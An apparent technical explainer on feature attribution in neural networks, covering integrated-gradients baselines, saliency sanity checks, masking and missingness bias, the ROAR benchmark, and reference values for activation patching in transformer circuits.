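Consider an image with one white pixel (*x*₁ = 1) and one grey pixel (*x*₂ = 0.5), and a model that multiplies them, so F = *x*₁*x*₂ = 0.5. The gradient for each pixel is the value of the other. From a black baseline, (0, 0), the path is (α, 0.5α), and the scores are

IG₁ = 1 × ∫₀¹ 0.5α dα = 0.25

IG₂ = 0.5 × ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.25

From a white baseline, (1, 1), the path is (1, 1 − 0.5α), and the scores are

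IG₁ = 0 × ∫₀¹ (1 − 0.5α) dα = 0

IG₂ = −0.5 × ∫₀¹ 1 dα = −0.5

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Score of the white pixel | Score of the grey pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The image and the model are the same in every row. With the black baseline, the two pixels matter equally. With the grey baseline, only the white pixel matters, and with the white baseline, only the grey pixel matters.

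Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the numbers from their baseline values to their input values in every possible order and averages the effects, which gives each number a score of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as partly subjective.

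### The case for black images and zero vectors

The original argument for a baseline is based on how people assign blame, by imagining the suspected cause absent and comparing the outcomes. Sundararajan and colleagues use the baseline to represent that absence. They recommend one for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the attribution scores add up to roughly the output itself.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that both produces a near-zero output and conveys "a complete absence of signal". The second condition is needed because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero. An attribution map computed with that photograph as the baseline would reflect the altered photograph as well as the input. For images, the paper suggests a black baseline, which contains no objects. Random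 noise contains none either, but the paper says black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

For text models, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline that replaces each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, with zeros. The rationale given is that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Unlike a black image given to an image model, this baseline isn't an input the text model could receive.

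In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) object that black images and noise are outliers to most trained networks, so comparing an input with them may mean little. They suspect that no fixed baseline can both suit every input and stay close to the data.

### Why black pixels cannot matter

A more basic problem is that the factor (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, whatever the gradient. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero even if the network's answer depends entirely on it, and a very dark pixel usually gets a small score.

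*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that a feature equal to its baseline value gets no attribution, even when it matters to the prediction. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph are not highlighted in the attribution map. Similarly, if a model has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of 0 gives that reading no attribution for the model's prediction of danger.

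In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion. They rejected a black baseline because melanomas are typically dark, so the lesion would differ little from the baseline and get almost no credit. They inferred this from the attribution formula and did not publish a map made with a black baseline. With noise baselines, most of the credit in their more robust networks fell inside the lesion.

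The black baseline hides the lesion's contribution and, because of completeness, also assigns it to other pixels. The scores must still add up to the full difference in output, so brighter pixels, such as the healthy skin around the lesion, receive the attribution that the lesion cannot. A doctor could conclude that the network relied on the wrong part of the photograph.

### Other baselines

Any single colour has the same problem, so researchers have proposed many alternatives.

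| Baseline | What counts as absent | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Brightness | Dark parts of the image |
| White | Darkness | Bright parts |
| Mean of the training images | Any difference from the average | Parts that look average |
| Random noise | Any regular structure | Scattered pixels that match the noise by chance |
| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail and sharp edges | Large smooth areas, which survive blurring |
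| Maximum distance (each pixel takes the value furthest from its own) | The input's actual colours | Outlines, which the baseline still contains |
| Maximum entropy (the model's output is as even as possible) | Whatever tips the model towards a label | Parts that happen to match the optimised image |
| Many training images, with their maps averaged | What distinguishes the input from other images | What the input shares with most of them |

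The maximum-distance baseline differs from the input at every pixel, so any pixel can receive attribution, but it carries information copied from the input. For a dark lesion on pale skin, the baseline would be a pale lesion on dark skin. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) objects that such an image is still informative. Tan instead searches for the image that maximises the entropy of the model's output, so that it is uninformative to the model rather than to a person. As with high-entropy prompts, an even output may come from conflicting evidence.

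Tan compared the baselines by replacing the pixels with high attribution scores and measuring how much the model's uncertainty increased. Baselines that produced larger increases scored higher. The maximum-entropy image did best on a simple digit classifier, with 0.321 against 0.250 for black. A single shade chosen for maximum entropy did best on a convolutional digit classifier (0.542 against 0.504), and Gaussian noise did best on a larger network for colour photographs (0.451 against 0.381). The maximum-distance baseline came last on both digit classifiers. Tan filled the replaced pixels with values from the maximum-entropy image, which probably favoured that baseline, so its loss on the third network is more informative than its wins.

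Averaging over training images is the idea behind expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced:

EG*ᵢ* = average over **x**′ and α of (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∂F/∂*xᵢ* (**x**′ + α(**x** − **x**′))

Here **x**′ is a random training image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A pixel that matches one training image differs from most others, so it can still receive credit. But a linear model with weights *wᵢ* still has a blind spot. Its gradient is constant, so the formula reduces to *wᵢ* times the pixel's difference from its average value, and a pixel at its average value scores zero. In a neural network, the gradient varies between baselines, so such a pixel can have a nonzero score.

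Erion and colleagues report that expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures with synthetic data. The margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67, and the measures overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 17 separate wins. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background.

### A baseline as part of the question

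An attribution score is by definition a comparison with a baseline, so the right baseline depends on the question. With a black baseline, the map for the melanoma photograph explains why the image gets a higher melanoma score than a black square. Both images are dark where the lesion is, so they differ mostly in the surrounding skin, and the map correctly highlights the skin. A dermatologist would rather ask how the photograph differs from one of healthy skin, which requires a picture of healthy skin as the baseline.

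Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explicitly design the baseline around the question being asked. They work with the activation **a** at one layer and a direction **v** that represents a concept, such as the colour red. Their baseline is **a** − λ**v**, the same activation with some of the concept removed. The concept's score is the output for **a** minus the output for this baseline. The baseline is informative about everything except the concept, as it should be for this purpose.

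This view doesn't make all baselines equally good. A baseline can be a poor match for the question, or so unlike the training data that the network's behaviour along the path is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Someone may also choose it for a reason unrelated to any question, such as zero being the software's default. Reporting the baseline and its output with the attribution map lets readers see what comparison the scores are based on.

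### Baselines for text

A zero vector worked well as the baseline in the original experiments on text. Attributions computed against it showed that a model predicting what kind of answer a question needs had learned an unwanted shortcut, treating the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. For a translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues replaced every token with zeros except the start and end markers. Keeping the start marker also seems wise in current language models, because many use it as an attention sink.

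The zero vector is a less suitable baseline for these newer models. Many of them rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the first attention step, so halving an embedding hardly changes what that step receives. Much of the change in output may therefore occur very close to the zero vector, where evenly spaced points on the path can miss it. The scores would then fail the completeness check because they would not add up to the total change in output.

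A padding token is an obvious alternative, but Himelstein and colleagues found that unmasked padding can make some chat models write nonsense. Whatever the baseline, the points between it and a word's embedding generally don't correspond to any word. A path between two images also passes through unusual inputs, but a person can look at them. For the same reason, an odd attribution map is easier to notice for an image than for a text.

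### The constant-shift test

If a change to the input makes no difference to the network, it should make no difference to the attribution map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into a null test. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then added a constant **m** to every image and adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel it:

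**w**·(**x** + **m**) + (*b* − **w**·**m**) = **w**·**x** + *b*

The two networks therefore compute identical activations and outputs for corresponding images. In the first experiment, **m** was −1 for every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0.

The plain gradient gave the same map for both networks, but multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to sharpen maps, gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, meaning the lowest pixel value in the data, but different maps when it was a vector of zeros. Zero stands for black in the first network and white in the second, so the zero baseline was a different image for each network.

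Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. The networks still gave identical outputs, but the checkerboard appeared in the maps for both baselines. When they calculated the shift from a hand-drawn cat, the cat was visible in the explanation for a digit.

Tan replies that the test is unfair unless the baseline shifts with the images. For a uniform shift, moving the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original map. Tan concludes that this does not work for patterned shifts, but the algebra suggests it should. The second network's output for **x** + **m** equals the first network's output for **x**, so adding **m** to both the input and the baseline reproduces the first network's output at every point on the original path.

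The test shows that a baseline must be defined as an image and converted in the same way as the input, not that the integrated gradients method is broken. It is easy to get this wrong because image software often subtracts the average colour first, so a vector of zeros represents the average colour instead of black.

### Randomising weights and labels

The constant-shift test changes the input values but preserves what the network computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the image and destroyed what the network had learned. In the weight-randomisation test, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the label-randomisation test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them,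 then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output for each pixel | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Map changes | Map changes and becomes patchier |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradient times the pixel or its difference from the baseline | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains |
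| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values removed at each layer on the way back | Hardly any change | Some change, but most of the digit still lights up |

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps, hardly changed when the model's weights were random. These two methods were the clear failures, and their maps most resembled the output of an edge detector.

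For integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The correlation between maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when the signs were kept, but most published heat maps remove them. Without signs, the ranking of pixels stayed similar and a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised.

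The outline survives because of the factor (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′), which also prevents the method from giving black pixels any score when the baseline is black. For a white digit on a black background, every background pixel therefore scores zero whatever the network, and only the digit can have nonzero scores. *GANMEX* likewise attributes maps that barely change when the weights are randomized to single-colour baselines. A person who sees a digit-shaped map may credit the network for a shape that came from subtracting the baseline.

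### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Later researchers agreed that a map should depend on the network but questioned what the tests measure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation again fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

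Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the result. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. Similar maps from trained and random networks would then not show a flaw in the method. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ, such as pairs of photographs where only one determines the label. For an espresso next to a baboon, the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's maps covered both. Guided backpropagation now passed the check as clearly as the plain gradient did.

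These tasks also serve as positive controls because the researchers know where the evidence is. Sturmfels and colleagues describe another such task, in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner of each digit image reveals the answer. The network relied heavily on the patch, and expected gradients highlighted it. A blurred edge detector wrongly highlighted the digit, although its result looks more convincing.

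Another objection is that the weight-randomisation test favours noisy maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a similarity index that Adebayo and colleagues used as one of their measures. The index includes a term for how strongly two maps vary together, so two unrelated maps of random noise score near zero and pass the test almost perfectly. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success. When Binder and colleagues instead covered highly scored regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did.

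They also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. If the lower layers pass on no information about the surface of a lake, randomised layers above them cannot respond to it, so the lake should get a low score both before and after. In ResNet-34, whose connections let information bypass a layer, randomising one layer left many of the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. Because the network had changed only partly, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

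The weight-randomisation test can expose a method whose maps ignore the network, provided that randomisation changes the network's output and the task allows the right map to change. It cannot rank the methods that pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but random noise would also have produced low similarity.

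### Attribution on a blank image

An attribution map of a blank image can separate the network's contribution from that of the image content. With a photograph, the outline of an object can enter the map through the factor (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′), the difference between the input and the baseline at pixel *i*. If the input is plain grey and the baseline plain black, this factor is the same for every pixel, so any pattern in the map comes from the gradients alone.

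Adebayo and colleagues' analysis of a network with one convolutional layer implies that a uniform image gives a flat map away from the border. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's positions around that pixel are active, and on a uniform image they are all active or all inactive. At an edge in a photograph, the pattern of active positions changes and so does the gradient, which is why even a random network of this kind produces maps that look like edge drawings. In a deeper network, zero-padding can spread position information inwards, so a blank image's map may contain bands or spots. Without the blank image for comparison, similar marks in a photograph's map would be mistaken for a response to the scene.

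In the toy case, the "dog" feature scored 0.7 on grey and 0 on black, so the attributions in a grey image's map add up to 0.7. If they are spread evenly, the feature probably responds to overall brightness. If they are concentrated near the border, padding is a more likely cause.

A blank image can be a misleading control in two ways. If it has the same colour as the baseline, integrated gradients give every pixel a score of zero for any network, so a clean map is uninformative. Display software can cause the opposite error, because it usually rescales each map by its own largest values. Scores of 0.0001 on a blank image can then look as bright as scores of 0.1 on a photograph. Drawing both maps on the same scale prevents this.

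## Masked and padded regions as stand-ins for missing information

Integrated gradients compares an input with an entirely empty baseline. Other attribution methods replace only parts of the input with something meant to be uninformative and record how the output changes.

The best known of these methods is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It divides a photograph into regions and makes many copies, each with a random selection of regions hidden. It then fits a linear formula to the network's scores for the class that it originally predicted:

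score ≈ *c* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if region *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight *wᵢ* is the region's attribution. The fit includes a small penalty on large weights.

Suppose a photograph has two regions, a dog's dark head and a pale lawn. The score for "dog" is 5 for the whole picture, 1 without the head, 4 without the lawn and 0 without either. LIME gives the head a weight of 4 and the lawn a weight of 1 (ignoring the penalty). If a black patch on the lawn looks like an object and lowers the score by another 5, while one on the head has no added effect, the four scores become 5, 1, −1 and −5. The lawn's weight rises to 6, so the fill makes the lawn seem more important than the dog's head.

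Researchers also hide regions to test attributions that some other method produced. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and prefers the method whose ranking makes accuracy fall fastest. For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two related scores. Let *f* be the model's confidence in its original prediction:

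sufficiency = *f*(full text) − *f*(top-ranked words only)

comprehensiveness = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without the top-ranked words)

If a model is 90% confident that a review is negative, 85% confident given only "boring" and "terrible", and 30% confident without those words, the sufficiency score is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85) and the comprehensiveness score is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30). A good explanation has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Both scores assume that whatever replaces the missing words has no effect of its own.

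### When the mask becomes evidence

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of a flatworm photograph with black squares and gave it to ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier. The network labeled the photograph "crossword puzzle" when the squares were placed randomly, and "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling" for two other selections of squares.

A grid of scattered black squares resembles a crossword, so the shape of the mask was probably evidence for that class. A fill can also cause errors without resembling anything, because the network was never trained on such images and responds to them unpredictably. In both cases, the output changes for reasons unrelated to the hidden content.

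These side effects can make a good attribution method look worse than chance. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss a deletion test in which removing random pixels sometimes lowered accuracy more than removing the top-ranked ones. Their explanation is that scattered grey or black pixels add confusing patterns, whereas the top-ranked pixels tend to be in compact areas.

### Measuring missingness bias

Jain and colleagues call this systematic distortion missingness bias. They measured it by removing squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They blacked out the squares for ResNet-50 and compared it with ViT-S, a vision transformer that turns each square into a token and can process an image with some tokens left out.

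| Measure | ResNet-50, blacked-out squares | ViT-S, dropped tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted classes across all images | Falls sharply as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" become common | Stays high |
| Share of images that keep their original prediction | Falls quickly, even when the least salient squares go first | Stays high, even with large parts missing |
| Similarity in meaning between the old and new class, when the prediction changes | Mostly unrelated once a quarter of the image is hidden | Still related |

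ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so unbiased predictions should have an entropy close to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If half of all predictions were "crossword puzzle" and the rest were spread evenly, the entropy would be about 6 bits. The other two measures are harder to interpret, since hiding the flatworm ought to change the prediction. Removing the least salient squares first reduces this problem, because these squares mostly show background.

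Filling the hidden squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to those with black. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise objects in completely blurred photographs. A fill that resembles the original is less likely to distort the network's predictions, but it is also more likely to reveal what it is supposed to hide.

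When the researchers blacked out squares for both models, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture. Dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Even then, a network could in principle work out the shape of the gap from the position codes of the remaining tokens.

### The effect on LIME

Jain and colleagues tested how much the fill colour affects explanations by running LIME with eight colours and comparing the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones did. For ViT-S, where masked tokens were dropped instead of filled, the explanations always agreed because there was no colour to vary, so their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

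The deletion test is more informative. For each network, the researchers removed regions in the order given by each of four rankings: the network's own LIME explanation, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking. For ViT-S, predictions changed fastest when regions were removed in the order of its own explanation, followed by the copy's, and the other two rankings had little effect. For ResNet-50, predictions changed at about the same rate under all four rankings.

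This does not prove that ResNet-50's explanations were worthless, because the test also used black squares, which may have changed so many predictions that even a perfect ranking would not have stood out. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares hidden, its own explanations did best. The retraining could have improved both the explanations and the test, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

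### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Retraining is expensive, and impossible for anyone who can only query a model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, March 2026) proposes correcting the model's outputs instead. Its motivating example is a vision transformer that detects brain tumours in MRI scans. The model correctly classified a complete scan as "tumour", but classified it as "healthy" after the researchers masked irrelevant areas but not the tumour. Across many scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers did not mask the central areas where tumours are most likely to be.

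They measure the bias by the KL divergence, Σ *p*′ log(*p*′/*p*), where *p*′ is a class's share of predictions on masked inputs and *p* its share on complete ones. If masking raised the share of "healthy" from 25% to 60%, the bias would be 0.4 × log(0.40/0.75) + 0.6 × log(0.60/0.25), or about 0.27 with natural logarithms. Errors that cancel out don't affect this measure, so the bias would be zero if equal numbers of predictions changed from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour".

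The correction, called MCal, leaves the model unchanged and transforms its logits **z** into W**z** + **b**. Sridhar and colleagues fit W and **b** so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the complete input. For the scan dataset, which has four classes, W and **b** contain only 20 numbers in total. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate, because the bias usually changes with how much of the input is hidden.

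They tested the method on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often left less bias than retraining or changing the architecture, without reducing accuracy. Much of its advantage over retraining seems to come from using separate corrections, since a single correction usually did worse than retraining. Built-in support for missing values was not a reliable alternative. On two of the three tabular datasets, it appeared to increase the bias of XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree model.

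The evidence for better explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP, which also hides features, had better sufficiency scores after the correction. Hiding the top-ranked areas also lowered the model's confidence less than before, which Sridhar and colleagues count as greater robustness. But Hase and colleagues call this drop comprehensiveness and regard a larger drop as the sign of a good explanation.

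The training target may explain part of the smaller drop. The correction is trained to reproduce the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may partly hide a change that an explanation should show.

A simple correction can also fix the class frequencies without changing the explanation. If LIME is fitted to logits, as in the version that Jain and colleagues used, adding **b** changes only the constant *c* and leaves every region's weight unchanged. Only W can change the ranking, by mixing the weights for different classes. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, but their results support this more strongly for class frequencies than for attributions.

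### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much of the accuracy lost in a deletion test can come from the fill that replaces the deleted pixels. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed for classification.

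For each ranking it tests, Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains five networks from scratch, and averages their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better score. As negative controls, the benchmark includes a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Only two kinds of method clearly beat it, and both combine many noisy copies of a map.

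The retrained networks are not the one that the attribution method was explaining, but Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the network did not need those pixels or other pixels contained the same information.

The second possibility is a serious problem for finding shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an older kind of image classifier that recognised many horse pictures by a photographer's source tag, present in about a fifth of them. A correct attribution map highlights the tag. But if researchers removed the tag and trained a new classifier, it could learn to recognise the horses instead. Accuracy might hardly change, and ROAR would give the correct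 map a poor score.

An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining also illustrates the objection. Each example has 16 features:

**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + **ε**/10

The label depends only on whether *z* is positive, and only four features contain *z* because the other entries of **a** are zero. The researchers removed the other twelve features first, a ranking they consider the worst possible. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began to remove the four informative features.

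The early fall in the ordinary deletion test correctly showed that the original model depended on the twelve "uninformative" features, although Hooker and colleagues treat it as a mistake by the test. All 16 features share the noise *η*, and the best linear model uses those twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features alone. ROAR instead showed, also correctly, that the data still contained enough information to predict the label. *GANMEX* draws a similar distinction, describing ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset.

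### Training the model to handle gaps

Hase and colleagues accept that, for a single trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the change in confidence. They argue for avoiding unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and its response to an unfamiliar replacement may instead reflect the random starting weights or the training settings.

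One example is a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and compares the classifier's predictions for the two. The classifier never saw the mask token while learning sentiment, so its prediction for that token depends largely on arbitrary details of training, and this prediction is used in every importance score.

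One proposal is to train the model on incomplete texts before anyone explains its predictions. Each training batch contains the original texts and copies that keep only 5 to 50% of the tokens, with the same labels. The deletion test then examines the same model that people use, which avoids the main objection to ROAR. Across six datasets, this training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. It raised accuracy on texts with random tokens removed by up to 22.9 points.

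Training models with gaps also made most explanations look worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the researchers searched random selections of words for the one with the highest comprehensiveness. The best selections averaged 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained with gaps. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to ordinary models' erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which makes it easy to find a deletion that sharply lowers their confidence. A high score on an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation.

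This method suits someone who is about to train a model. It cannot explain a model already in use, because additional training would change that model. For an existing transformer, the practical option is to hide tokens in the way that disturbs the model least. In tests on ordinary language models, Hase and colleagues found that blocking attention to the removed tokens or using the mask token worked best. Replacing the tokens' embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did.

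### Mask shape after retraining

Retraining makes the fill familiar to the network, but the shape of the mask still affects the result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on bird photographs with two masks that contain no information about any network. One mask removed scattered random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area.

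| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels (%) | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

The random rectangle scores far better as an explanation under ROAR than the random pixels do. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for a large missing region.

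Attribution maps can benefit from the same effect. Song and colleagues blurred the maps, which makes the masks more compact but cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and also helped in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to stop the mask's shape from revealing the class. A comparison between two attribution methods should therefore include a random mask as clumped as the methods' own masks, because scattered random pixels are too easy to beat.

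### Testing a border with several fills

Lapuschkin and colleagues used fills differently, to check an attribution finding about padding. The neural network they studied labels everyday objects in photographs. It needed square inputs, so the software padded each photograph by copying the pixels along its edges. They computed heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's score for a class among the pixels, and sorted the maps into groups automatically. In one group of "aeroplane" images, much of the relevance lay on the top and bottom borders. The network had apparently learned to treat a plain border, such as one copied from a clear sky, as evidence for an aeroplane.

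To test this, they made the images square in other ways and measured the change in the "aeroplane" score.

| New border | What it changes | Average effect on aeroplane images |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored image content | Can add clouds or other structure | Lower score |
| None (image cropped to a square) | Removes the padding and enlarges the centre | Lower score |
| Sky blue | Keeps the border plain and sky-coloured | Smaller decrease than cropping |
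| One random colour | Keeps the border plain but changes its colour | Larger decrease than sky blue |
| Random noise | Replaces the plain area with fine structure | Largest decrease |

Alone, the lower score with noise would be weak evidence, because an unfamiliar border might disturb the network regardless of what it had learned. The comparison with plain colours is more convincing, because a random colour is also artificial but lowered the score less than noise did, as expected if the network responds to a lack of structure. The heat maps for the centre of the noise-padded images also stayed almost the same, so the noise did not seem to disrupt how the network processed the photograph.

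The researchers then repeated the test on images that were not labelled as aeroplanes. A plain sky-blue border raised the "aeroplane" score compared with copied pixels, while mirrored content, cropping and noise lowered it. General disruption would not easily explain the increase. The effect was also stronger for about 3,800 landscape images, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait images, which need it at the sides. This matches the original heat maps, where the relevance was mostly at the top and bottom.

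## Reference values in ablation and activation patching

Researchers who ablate part of a network have to put something in its place, just as they do when they hide part of a photograph. Inside a network the replacement is a vector, and nobody can tell whether it is neutral by looking at it.

Much of this research concerns circuits. A transformer language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. The model can therefore be treated as a graph, with components as nodes and the routes from each component to later ones as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task.

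The most studied circuit, in the early language model GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers call this the indirect-object task. They find such circuits with activation patching, which takes three runs. The clean run stores the model's activations for the original sentence, and the corrupted run stores them for a sentence without the relevant signal, such as one with three unrelated names. In the third run, researchers process one of these sentences again, replace one component's activation with the one stored for the other sentence, and measure how the output changes. Copying the corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component was necessary, while copying the clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer.

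To test a whole circuit, researchers keep its activations and replace everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, score the result by how far the right name stays ahead of the wrong one:

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with everything outside the circuit replaced) / (logit difference in the full model)

### A worked example

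Suppose a toy circuit consists of one attention head that favours the right name with strength 2. A component outside the circuit registers how strongly the sentence calls for a name. Its value *B* is 1, 2 or 3 on three prompts, and it amplifies the head's effect up to a limit:

logit difference = 2 × min(*B*, 2)

The full model's logit differences are 2, 4 and 4, with an average of 3.33. To test the circuit, we must replace *B*.

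| Replacement for *B* | Logit differences on the three prompts | Faithfulness (ratio of averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0% |
| The average, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 120% |
| The value from a randomly chosen prompt | 3.33 on average for each | 100% |

The model and the circuit are the same in every row. Replacing *B* with zero leaves the head with no effect, because it removes the signal that a name belongs there. Replacing *B* with its average scores higher than the full model, because the average always reaches the limit and real prompts do not always reach it. Replacing *B* with its value from a random prompt gives a perfect score, although the result on any single prompt may be 2 instead of 4.

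A score can also exceed 100% when the replacement removes a component that normally lowers the right name's logit. It falls below 0% when the wrong name's logit exceeds the right name's.

Another version of the score also uses the reference to define its zero point. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), faithfulness is

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(∅)),

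where *m* is the logit difference or another measure of performance, and *m*(∅) is its value when every component has been replaced. A circuit that reaches 3 where the full model reaches 4 scores 75% by the first formula. If the model still reaches 2 with everything replaced, the same circuit scores (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 50%.

### What each reference removes and adds

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the usual references precisely. Below, *A*(*x*) is a component's activation on input *x*.

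| Reference | Replacement for *A*(*x*) | What it removes | What it leaves in | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including what is the same for all inputs | Nothing | A state the later layers have never met |
| Mean | The average of *A* over a dataset | Differences between the inputs in that dataset | Whatever those inputs share | An average that no real input produces |
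| Resampling | *A*(*x*′) for another input *x*′ drawn at random | The link between the activation and *x* | Whatever the inputs share, and the usual spread of values | The content of *x*′ |
| Gaussian noise | *A*(*x*) plus random noise | Part of the information about *x* | A blurred copy of *A*(*x*) | Patterns unlike the network's own activations |
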